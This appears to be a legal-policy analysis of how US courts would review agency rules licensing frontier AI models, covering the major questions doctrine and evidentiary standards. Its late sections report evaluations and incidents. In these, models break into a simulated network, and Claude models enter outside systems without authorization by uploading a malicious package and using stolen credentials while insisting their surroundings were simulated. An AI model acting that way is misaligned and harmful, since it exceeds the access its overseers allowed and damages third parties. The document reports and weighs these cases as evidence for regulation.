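In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes to young people. It argued that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were "devices" for delivering it, which fit the statutory definitions fairly well. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the argument 5–4. The FDA had said for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had meanwhile passed several tobacco laws. The majority did not believe that Congress had handed the agency such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

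Two of the next important cases came from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 the Court ended a nationwide pause on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had ordered. A 1944 law let the CDC take measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading, and evicted people often move in with others. The justices thought the connection between eviction and the spread of disease was too weak to support a power over housing. They used the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental aid as a rough measure of the economic impact.

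In January 2022 the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take a weekly test at their own expense. OSHA regulates workplace hazards, and in half a century it had never issued a broad public health rule of this kind. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court allowed the health department to require vaccination for millions of workers at hospitals and other facilities that take federal health funds. Congress had told the department to protect patients in those facilities, and the department had long set infection-control rules for them.

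The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The case concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 EPA rule limiting carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had always taken to mean equipment or methods that helped a plant run more cleanly. The plan's limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them that way. Owners would have had to produce less power, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere or buy credits from others who had cut emissions.

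The EPA expected coal's share of US electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030. It projected billions of dollars in compliance costs, dozens of coal plant closures and tens of thousands of lost jobs. Another federal agency estimated that the rule would reduce economic output by at least $1 trillion by 2040.

The Court ruled 6–3 against the EPA. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a shift from coal to wind could be described as a "system", but said that almost anything else could be too, and he called the word "an empty vessel". The EPA had found its new power in a rarely used part of the Act. It had admitted that planning the electric grid required expertise it did not traditionally need. The plan also amounted to a carbon trading program, which Congress had repeatedly declined to create.

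A year later, President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt failed by the same margin. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs during a national emergency. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court (2023) held that "modify" implies a limited change, whereas the Secretary was rewriting the program. Capozzi's *Biden v. Nebraska and the Continued Refinement of the Major Questions Doctrine* describes how the Court treated mass cancellation as economically and politically major. But Davis Polk's *Biden v. Nebraska and the major questions doctrine* points out that the majority also said the plan failed on an ordinary reading of the statute, so the doctrine was only an additional reason.

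### The signs courts look for

Courts have no formula for deciding whether a question is major, and no fixed sum like the dollar thresholds that determine when an agency must prepare a full economic analysis. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the fullest list of signs that a question is major in a separate opinion in *West Virginia*, but the justices disagree about how much some of them matter.

A rule usually shows the economic sign of a major question if it would cost private companies billions of dollars or control a large part of the economy. Political controversy is another sign, especially when an agency tries to settle a question that Congress and the states are still debating. Gorsuch added intrusion into areas that states traditionally regulate, such as landlord-tenant relations.

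Courts are suspicious when an agency claims to find a major power in a decades-old statute. If earlier officials would have wanted the power but did not use it, a judge may infer that the agency lacks it. A developer challenging an FTC rule on frontier models could cite the commission's decision to drop its order against Rytr.

A mismatch between the rule and the agency's expertise also counts against the agency, as when a health agency tries to regulate housing. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Justice Kagan treated such a mismatch as central to the earlier cases. Justice Gorsuch replied that the Court had never required one, since it had stopped the FDA from regulating nicotine even though a drug agency is a reasonable choice to do so.

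Failed bills in Congress are the most disputed sign that a question is major. A bill can fail because members oppose the idea, but also because they run out of time or think the agency already has the power. Gorsuch answered that judges use failed bills only to decide whether a question is major, not to interpret the statute.

The Court also considers what else the agency could do if its argument were right. The EPA said it would never demand a shift large enough to make power unaffordable or unreliable. Roberts thought this made matters worse, because it meant the EPA alone would decide how high prices could go.

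### The 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President respond to foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. The President may then, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

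On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" does not normally include the power to tax. The government could not name any other federal statute in which it did. When Congress had delegated power over tariffs, it had used words such as "duty" and had usually limited the tariffs' size or duration. No earlier President had used the Act to impose tariffs in its nearly 50 years. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the key provision, and none of the 98 that were not in dispute involved raising revenue.

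The justices divided into three groups over the major questions doctrine:

| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | View of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applied, and the Act lacked clear authorization |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary interpretation was enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The authorization was clear, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

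The part of Roberts's opinion that applied the doctrine therefore had the support of only three justices. Lower courts have to follow the holding on tariffs but not that part.

The government argued that courts should read emergency statutes generously because Congress writes them for events it cannot foresee. Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected this argument in the student loan case. He also observed that emergencies tend to last. Dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 Act remain in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis. An agency that called frontier AI an emergency would therefore still need clear authorization.

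Whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs is less settled. Roberts rejected an exception for tariffs because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, but he did not decide whether other powers that affect foreign affairs would be exempt. Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress often deliberately gives the President broad discretion in that field.

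An agency might try to avoid the major questions doctrine by describing AI as a national security matter. Kavanaugh's group would not apply the doctrine to a true foreign affairs statute, and Kagan's group does not apply it at all. Six justices might therefore use ordinary statutory interpretation for a law on sending model weights abroad. But the example rule would be hard to classify as foreign affairs, because it bars an American company from releasing a model to American customers.

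### A special rule or common sense?

Justices who accept the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, meaning that a court won't find that Congress has done something unusual unless the statute clearly says so. Courts already use such rules to protect constitutional principles. For example, they assume that a new law does not punish past conduct unless it plainly says it does. In Gorsuch's view, the major questions doctrine protects the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress. Under this approach, a judge may have to reject the most natural reading of a statute because the statute's language isn't clear enough.

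Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as part of reading words in context. In the student loan case, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park in another city and stays overnight at a hotel. The instruction literally covers the trip, but few parents would think they had approved it. The answer would be different if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. In Barrett's view, a judge applying the doctrine is still looking for the most natural meaning, and context can make an authorization clear without precise words.

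In the tariff case, Barrett objected that Gorsuch's version of the major questions doctrine would let judges obstruct a choice the Constitution allows Congress to make. She wrote that the Court had not yet adopted that version. The majority in *West Virginia* demanded "clear congressional authorization" but never used the phrase "clear-statement rule" in its analysis. Kavanaugh stressed that Congress does not need "magic words".

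Suppose a new law told an agency to "ensure that frontier models are safe before deployment" and paid for a testing laboratory and 200 inspectors, but did not mention prohibiting a release. Barrett might see the laboratory, the inspectors and the words "before deployment" as evidence that Congress meant the agency to have that power. Gorsuch would be more likely to ask where Congress had given the agency power to refuse permission. Until a majority of the Court chooses between the two approaches, Congress should draft for Gorsuch's, which is stricter.

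### The example rule under an old statute and a new one

The table compares two possible legal bases for the example rule. One is the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, assuming a judge would accept that a model might be an "article". The other is a new law that expressly requires an agency to prohibit the release of frontier models until they pass outside tests.

| Sign | Consumer Product Safety Act | New AI statute |
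|---|---|---|
| Economic size | Present, since the rule could delay the main products of several very large companies | Still present, but Congress has accepted the cost |
| Political controversy | Present, since Congress is still debating whether to require testing | Congress has settled the main dispute |
| New power in an old statute | Strongly present, since the commission has never used the Act to license general-purpose software | Absent |
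| Mismatch with expertise | Present, since the commission knows about household injuries, not biological weapons | Slight, because Congress has chosen the agency |
| Bills that Congress declined to pass | Present to some degree, and stronger if the pending AI bills lapse in January 2027 | Absent, since the bill passed |

As a hypothetical example of the economic scale, if four developers each released two covered models a year, testing delayed each release by two months, and each model would have earned $500 million a month, the rule would delay or eliminate $8 billion in revenue a year. Developers would earn some of that money later, so the loss would be smaller. But a court would also consider the effect on businesses waiting to use the models, and the Supreme Court has treated costs in the billions as a sign of a major question.

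Under the new statute, the question would be just as important, but Congress would have answered it. A court could still apply the doctrine if the agency read its authority too broadly. For example, an agency with authority to set "safety criteria" might decide that a model is unsafe if it would put too many people out of work. A judge would probably doubt that Congress had used that phrase to delegate national employment policy.

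A clear statute must also satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress can give away. The Court applies this limit through the "intelligible principle" test and expects Congress to give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy. Justice Gorsuch would prefer a stricter test.

Opponents of regulation could argue that any licensing rule for frontier models raises a major question. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and run a company's customer service, so whoever controls its release has some control over all those activities. Congress has considered dozens of AI bills without creating a federal license, and the President's June 2026 order expressly disclaimed one. On this view, even a rule covering only five companies would be major if the rest of the economy depended on their products.

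Supporters of narrower rules would answer that the doctrine depends on the power an agency claims, and that AI is not a special category. If a talking toy told children how to light matches, the product safety commission could act against the toy without claiming power over the AI industry. The vaccine rule for health workers affected millions of people, but the Court upheld it because it resembled what the department already did.

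*Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the gun-kit case, also supports this argument. The 1968 law covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. Police asked the government to trace about 1,600 homemade guns without serial numbers in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the federal firearms agency applied the law to the kits, requiring sellers to get licenses and run background checks. Gorsuch, the strongest defender of the major questions doctrine, wrote the opinion upholding the rule. He noted that someone who had never seen one of the kits built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. He relied on the ordinary meaning of the text and did not apply the doctrine. The kits were fairly new, but the agency was still regulating the sale of guns.

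The narrower view is persuasive for hazards that an agency already handles, but a narrow rule can rest on a broad claim of authority. Suppose the product safety commission barred only models that score above a set level on a test of virology skills. The rule might affect three models, but the commission would be claiming that every AI model is an "article", which would give it power over all of them. After *West Virginia*, a court would consider the breadth of that claim.

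The example rule goes further, because it allows a model's release only if the model meets the government's criteria. Roberts distinguished a pollution rule that happens to reduce coal's market share from one that sets that share. Similarly, a security standard that sometimes delays a release is easier to defend than a general ban on release without approval. Under an old statute, the example rule would almost certainly raise a major question.

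### Why proof of danger does not help

The FDA lost its case for regulating cigarettes despite having excellent evidence of their harm. It found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and the Court agreed that smoking was "perhaps the single most significant threat to public health in the United States".

The two vaccine cases are an even clearer comparison, because the Court decided them on the same day and on much the same medical evidence. The government estimated that the OSHA rule would save over 6,500 lives. The justices did not dispute this figure and said that weighing lives against costs was not their job. The health department won because its statute was better suited to its rule.

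In *West Virginia*, the Supreme Court accepted that forcing a move away from coal might be "sensible", but it still required the agency to have authorization from Congress. Likewise, proof that frontier AI is dangerous would give an agency a strong reason to ask Congress for the power to regulate it, but the agency would still need Congress to grant that power.

Dramatic evidence may weaken the agency's legal position. In the tariff case, the government told the justices that trade deals based on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts cited the figure to show how major the question was. If an agency called AI a threat to civilization, developers could similarly argue that its rule raises a major question.

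Evidence can help the agency indirectly, though it does not change what Congress has authorized. It may let the agency replace a general ban with a rule about a specific hazard that its statute already covers. Years of testing models would also make it harder for a developer to claim that the subject is outside the agency's expertise.

### The dispute over the doctrine

Critics consider the doctrine a judicial invention that overrides what Congress wrote. Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress uses broad language on purpose because it cannot foresee everything, and she later defended *Chevron* on similar grounds. If judges require specific language for every important problem, broad delegations will be least useful when a problem is serious and unexpected, as problems with AI may well be.

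Critics also say nobody can tell in advance which questions a court will consider major. The Cato Institute's article *West Virginia v. EPA* argues that Roberts gave lower courts little guidance because he began with the size of the question and spent too little time on the statute. An agency that cannot predict the answer may abandon a rule that a court would have upheld.

Defenders reply that the idea is old. Gorsuch traces it to earlier cases. In one from 1786, an English court ruled against a company of knife makers that had seized a member's badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its trade, but had not expressly allowed it to confiscate property. Barrett accepts that such cases show how people understood delegated power, but she doesn't think they prove that the Supreme Court adopted a strict clear-statement rule.

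Gorsuch's best argument is that Congress can more easily correct a court that wrongly denies an agency a major power than one that wrongly finds the agency has it. Congress can grant the power by passing an ordinary law, which a President who wants the power would sign. But it may be unable to take the power away, because the President can veto the bill and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

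The tariff ruling weakens the charge that the doctrine serves only to block Democratic policies, since three conservative justices used it against a Republican President's main economic program. The ruling also strengthens the complaint that the doctrine is unpredictable, because the six justices who accepted it split evenly over whether the words "regulate" and "importation" were clear enough.

Gorsuch's argument about mistakes also assumes that Congress will act in time. After the Court ruled against the FDA in 2000, Congress took nine years to give the agency power over tobacco. Cigarettes changed little in that time, but many generations of AI models would come out during a similar delay.

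## Proving a risk before the harm has happened

An agency with a clear AI statute would still have to show that untested frontier models are dangerous enough to regulate, even though the worst feared harms have not occurred. Courts have dealt with this problem before, mostly in cases about chemicals. They have often let agencies act on predictions, but have also struck down rules that rested on weak data or on a presumption instead of a finding.

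### What substantial evidence means

Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as supporting a finding, even if it doesn't outweigh the evidence against it. If two good studies reach opposite conclusions about whether a model helps amateurs make a toxin, a court could uphold an agency's finding based on either one, provided the agency addressed the other.

Some courts once applied the test by looking only for evidence in the agency's favor. Open Casebook's *Review of Fact* reprints a complaint by three members of a government committee that judges had to "read only one side of the case". The APA now requires review of the whole record. In *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951), the labor board found that a company had fired a man for testifying against its interests, although the examiner who heard the witnesses had disagreed. The Supreme Court held that judges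 must consider whatever detracts from a finding, including the examiner's contrary view.

The threshold for substantial evidence is still modest. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a former construction worker had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that there were hundreds of thousands of jobs he could do, but declined to hand over the private surveys behind her numbers because they contained her clients' confidential information. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that her testimony could be substantial evidence anyway, and Justice Kagan wrote that the threshold "is not high".

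An expert who had seen a developer's confidential test results might help an AI agency in the same way. But commenters on a proposed rule can't question the agency's expert at a hearing, as Biestek's lawyer could in his case, so courts expect the agency to publish the main data it relies on.

Congress has extended the substantial-evidence test from formal hearings to ordinary rulemaking in several statutes:

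- the Occupational Safety and Health Act, for workplace standards
- the Consumer Product Safety Act, for product standards and bans
- the Toxic Substances Control Act, for EPA restrictions on chemicals
- the FTC Act, for rules on unfair or deceptive practices

### Is it a stricter test?

The classic argument that the substantial-evidence standard demands no more than arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (1984). Data-processing companies challenged the Federal Reserve's decision to let banks' parent companies compete with them. Judge Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court two years later, wrote the opinion.

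Scalia reasoned that the arbitrary-and-capricious test is a catch-all for unreasonable agency actions that the more specific grounds miss. An agency acts arbitrarily if it finds a fact without evidence that a reasonable person would accept, so this test requires as much factual support as the substantial-evidence test. The tests differ only in that, after a formal hearing, the agency must find that support in the hearing record.

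Other judges have treated the tests as distinct. In *Association of Bank Travel Bureaus Inc v. Board of Governors*, a 1978 dispute over banks that ran travel agencies, an appeals court refused to apply the substantial evidence test to an informal rule, considering it the wrong standard. That year, the federal appeals court in New Orleans reviewed the Consumer Product Safety Commission's safety standard for swimming pool slides. It said Congress had put the substantial evidence test into the consumer product law so that courts would look harder at the commission's work. The court set aside requirements for warning signs and a ladder chain, partly because the commission had little evidence that they would prevent injuries. The same court repeated the stricter view in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), when it struck down most of a ban on asbestos.

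Scalia's logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't explain why Congress put the phrase in these statutes. Legislators who did so often wanted closer review, and some judges have applied it. The choice of court may therefore matter more to a developer than the label. The consumer product law lets a company sue either in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where it has its principal place of business, so a developer based in Texas could sue in the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans.

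### The *Benzene* case

The agency must also know which finding it has to support. In 1971 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, limited the industrial chemical benzene to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Researchers later linked benzene to leukemia, mainly in workers exposed to much higher levels. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly $200 million more in the first year. By its own figures, the cut would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers.

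In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens (1980) wrote that OSHA had skipped a step in its reasoning. Unless someone proved that a carcinogen had a safe level, the agency's general policy was to presume it had none and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It therefore asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was feasible, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

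The Supreme Court struck down the new limit 5–4, though no single opinion had a majority. Stevens started from the statute's definition of a standard as a measure "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before OSHA could tighten the limit, it had to make a significant-risk finding, showing that the existing exposure posed a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it.

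Stevens then put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show with substantial evidence that long-term exposure to 10 ppm "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Congress had made companies prove safety in some other laws, but not in this one. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. According to a summary in ELR, an environmental law reporter, Justice Lewis Powell wrote separately but agreed that OSHA had failed to meet its burden.

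OSHA had argued that such a burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens gave two examples to show that it would not. If the odds were one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. If they were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The agency could decide where to draw the line between such cases and did not have to calculate an exact probability.

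He also allowed OSHA to be cautious. The statute required OSHA to use the "best available evidence", so the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could choose assumptions that erred toward overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, to learn whether the limit was strict enough.

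OSHA might have won if it had used an industry witness's estimate of the risk. The witness expected existing exposures to cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. If the same people held those jobs for 45 years, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one in 2,000 workers. This is half the risk in Stevens's gasoline example, and an agency could reasonably have called it significant. OSHA instead dismissed the estimate and offered none of its own.

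The following year, the Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). OSHA had relied on a study of how lung disease in textile workers increased with the amount of cotton dust they breathed. About 25% of workers suffered at least mild disease at one level of dust, compared with about 13% at the proposed limit. In 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm benzene limit, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

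### What *Benzene* would mean for AI

In the *Benzene* case, the Court was interpreting one statute, so Congress could set a different threshold for AI. But if an AI law referred only to "safe" models or "unreasonable" risk, developers would ask a court to require a similar finding.

A finding of significant risk involves two probabilities, the chance of harm and the agency's confidence that the chance is high enough to be significant. Suppose an agency considers a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack significant, and is 60% confident that frontier models create at least that much risk. The agency has met a more-likely-than-not burden, even though an attack in any given year remains unlikely. A developer therefore can't rebut the finding just by arguing that a catastrophe is improbable.

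A rule covering every AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations would raise a problem similar to inferring the risk of low doses from high ones. Laboratory results from the most capable model do not show that models just above the threshold are dangerous, so a court following *Benzene* would ask for evidence about those models.

Stevens's examples also measure risk per exposed person, which suits a workplace better than a rare disaster. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 Americans, the average would be 10 deaths a year. In a population of about 340 million, each person's risk of death over 45 years would be about one in 750,000, which looks trivial by the standard of the gasoline example. Congress should therefore say that the agency may consider the size of a disaster as well as the odds for an individual.

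### Rulings that accepted predictions

An earlier case shows how the severity of a potential harm can count. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. It knew that lead was poisonous and that car exhaust spread it widely, but it could not identify anyone harmed by leaded gasoline alone, because people were also exposed to lead from food, water and paint.

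In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit upheld the order 5–4. Judge J. Skelly Wright read "endanger" to mean threaten with harm, so the agency did not have to wait for actual harm. He held that a small chance of a grave injury could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a slight one. The EPA could combine theory, laboratory work and population studies, even though none of them settled the question alone. Wright reviewed the studies closely but did not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect. Congress endorsed the approach in 1977 by amending the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

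The Supreme Court went further in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). When deciding whether to license nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. No permanent burial site existed, so the commission had no experience to test this against. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption, saying that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

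The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty of its assumption and had balanced that assumption with pessimistic ones about other stages of the fuel cycle. It also used the prediction to describe environmental effects under a law that requires agencies to study them. A rule that keeps products off the market needs more support than such a description does. Because the commission's prediction was reassuring, the case would equally help a future agency that decided frontier models were safe enough to leave alone.

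### Rulings that rejected thin or worst-case evidence

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde in homes and schools. Its main evidence of a cancer risk was a study in which 103 of about 240 rats developed nasal tumors after breathing formaldehyde at around 14 ppm, roughly a hundred times the average level in the insulated houses. The Commission used a computer model to estimate from this study a risk of up to 51 cancers per million people.

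The appeals court in New Orleans struck down the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. CPSC* (1983). It said a single study of this size could not support a precise estimate, because 20 more or 20 fewer rats with tumors would have changed the result drastically. The court also criticized the measurements taken in houses, many of them the homes of people who had complained.

The court's criticism of the evidence from houses is stronger than its criticism of the rat study. If the risk estimate were proportional to the number of tumors, 20 fewer tumors would lower it by only about a fifth. The court decided the case two months before *Baltimore Gas*, and other judges might be more receptive to animal studies today. But the decision is still a warning to an agency that bases a national ban on one laboratory result.

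The agency in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023) made a different mistake. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not "likely" to jeopardize a protected species. Ropes from lobster traps can entangle and kill North Atlantic right whales, but whales often die unseen, and investigators often cannot tell whose rope was responsible. Where the data were uncertain, the fisheries service chose assumptions that favored the whales because it believed Congress required this.

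The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach. It held that a statute about what is likely requires the agency's best estimate of what will probably happen, not a series of worst-case assumptions. The service had treated its caution as a legal duty, so the judges had no scientific judgment to defer to.

### Why some predictions survive

The wording of the statute accounts for much of the difference. Suppose good evidence supports a 10% chance that a new model will enable an attack that kills thousands. The agency would probably win under a law about products that "may endanger" the public, but would probably lose on the same evidence under one about products "likely to cause" such an attack. It would have a good case under a significant-risk test if it explained why 10% was significant.

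The quality of the data matters too, especially how closely the test conditions match the ones the agency wants to regulate. OSHA's dust study covered textile workers breathing textile dust, whereas the formaldehyde ban relied on extrapolating from rats to people and from very high concentrations to low ones.

Acknowledging uncertainty helps, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission published its formaldehyde model and data and still lost in court. The more damaging error is to rely on a presumption instead of a finding, as both OSHA and the fisheries service did. An AI agency would repeat that error if it justified a rule by saying that no developer had proved its models safe. Its case would be stronger if it gave a range for the risk, said which assumptions were cautious, and explained why experts accept them.

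The judges' attitudes also affect the outcome. *Ethyl* and *Benzene* were each decided by one vote, so the dividing line is only approximate.

### Evidence from a simulated network

An agency writing the example rule at the end of 2026 would have far better evidence about hacking than it would have a year earlier. Some of the best comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on December 1, reports how three OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into.

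The network belonged to a fictional research company. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) explains that each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network account. The model had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The two Astra models devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools.

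Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In AISI's earlier tests of an easier, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

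A model with a true success rate of 78% has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so twelve successes do not prove that a model always succeeds. The agency could still find, with reasonable confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks into this network in most attempts without human help. It could also find that outside testing before release is practical, since AISI tested a pre-release version over four days in November.

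A challenger would have plenty to attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public product.
- The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organizations now use.
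- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect.
- AISI did not estimate how likely a real attack was.

Testing a model with its safeguards disabled is open to a serious objection if customers reach the model through the developer's website. The agency would need evidence of how often people get around the safeguards, or of how easily someone could steal the model. The objection is much weaker for an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, and the developer cannot stop users from removing its safeguards, so a test without them comes closer to actual use. The agency might need separate findings for the two kinds of release.

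Other tests partly answer the complaint that the target was artificial. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The increase supports a finding of rapid improvement, but the developer could cite the Elite result in its defense.

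The agency could easily deal with the configuration error in advance by asking AISI to fix the network and rerun the test. Citing the perfect score without mentioning the error would be much riskier, because *Universal Camera* requires the court to consider evidence against the finding.

### Evidence of real attacks

The agency would also need to connect these abilities with harm outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had disrupted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The incident helps show that criminals and spies will use models this way, but one company's account of one campaign is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

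Official British assessments are broader, but they changed during 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If an agency had closed its record in October, the record would not have included the NCSC's observation.

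The November assessment poses another problem for the example rule. The NCSC said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Many were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. A developer would argue that the damage comes from models that may fall below 10^26 operations and from organizations that neglect basic security. The agency would have to explain what testing the largest models adds.

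An agency could use the NCSC's forecast as some of the missing evidence of how likely the harm is. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) states that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile activity. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase normally means a chance of about 80% to 90%. This would meet a more-likely-than-not burden for a finding that attacks will become faster and more numerous, but it would not show that they will become catastrophic.

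### Anthropic's assessment of four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. All four occurred in security exercises that an outside partner had built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real.

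Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After rerunning parts of them with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time in the replications.

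These incidents support a finding that frontier models have already harmed outsiders by taking unauthorized actions, so the agency would not have to rely on prediction for that point. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own models' faults, which makes its account more credible than a critic's would be.

A challenger would reply that the models ran without their usual safeguards, in exercises that told them to attack something. Anthropic considered such behavior unlikely in ordinary use and found no attempt by the models to hide evidence or coordinate with other models. It also tested its newer safeguards and found that one set would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

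The assessment does not give a rate that a court could use. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. But the search missed some records, and many of the models may never have had a working connection, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. An agency should not present either the low rate or a higher one as a measured probability.

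The biggest problem for the example rule is that the harm happened during testing. A developer could argue that requiring more tests would create more chances for such accidents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehavior this severe, which raises doubt that outside tests would do better. The agency could respond by requiring isolated test systems and citing the new evaluations that Anthropic built after the incidents. It would still need evidence that those evaluations work on models nobody has tested yet.

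### Developers' own risk ratings

Developers rate their models' dangers before release, and an agency could use those ratings as evidence. A model meets OpenAI's top level for hacking, "Critical," if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

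Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. A court should give that statement limited weight, because a company that cannot rule out a danger has not found that the danger exists. An agency that relied on the statement alone would come close to repeating OSHA's mistake with benzene.

OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the test results support that rating for both Astra models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the lower "High" rating according to SiliconANGLE, failed every attempt on the same network. The ratings matched an independent test for these three models, which is encouraging, but three models are too few to show that the ratings generally work.

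A rating also describes what a model can do, while the statutory test might be how dangerous it is to release. OpenAI could say without contradiction that a model has Critical abilities and that its safeguards make release acceptable, so the agency would have to examine the safeguards separately. Other developers use different scales, so the agency could not assume that a "High" rating from one company means the same as a "High" rating from another.

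Using the ratings in court might also make companies less frank when they write them. If a frank rating helped the government ban a product, company lawyers would push for vaguer ones. An agency could reduce the problem by setting its own scale and asking developers for the underlying results, if Congress gave it the power to demand them.

### Hacking, biological misuse and loss of control

The case for regulation is not equally strong for every danger that people associate with frontier models.

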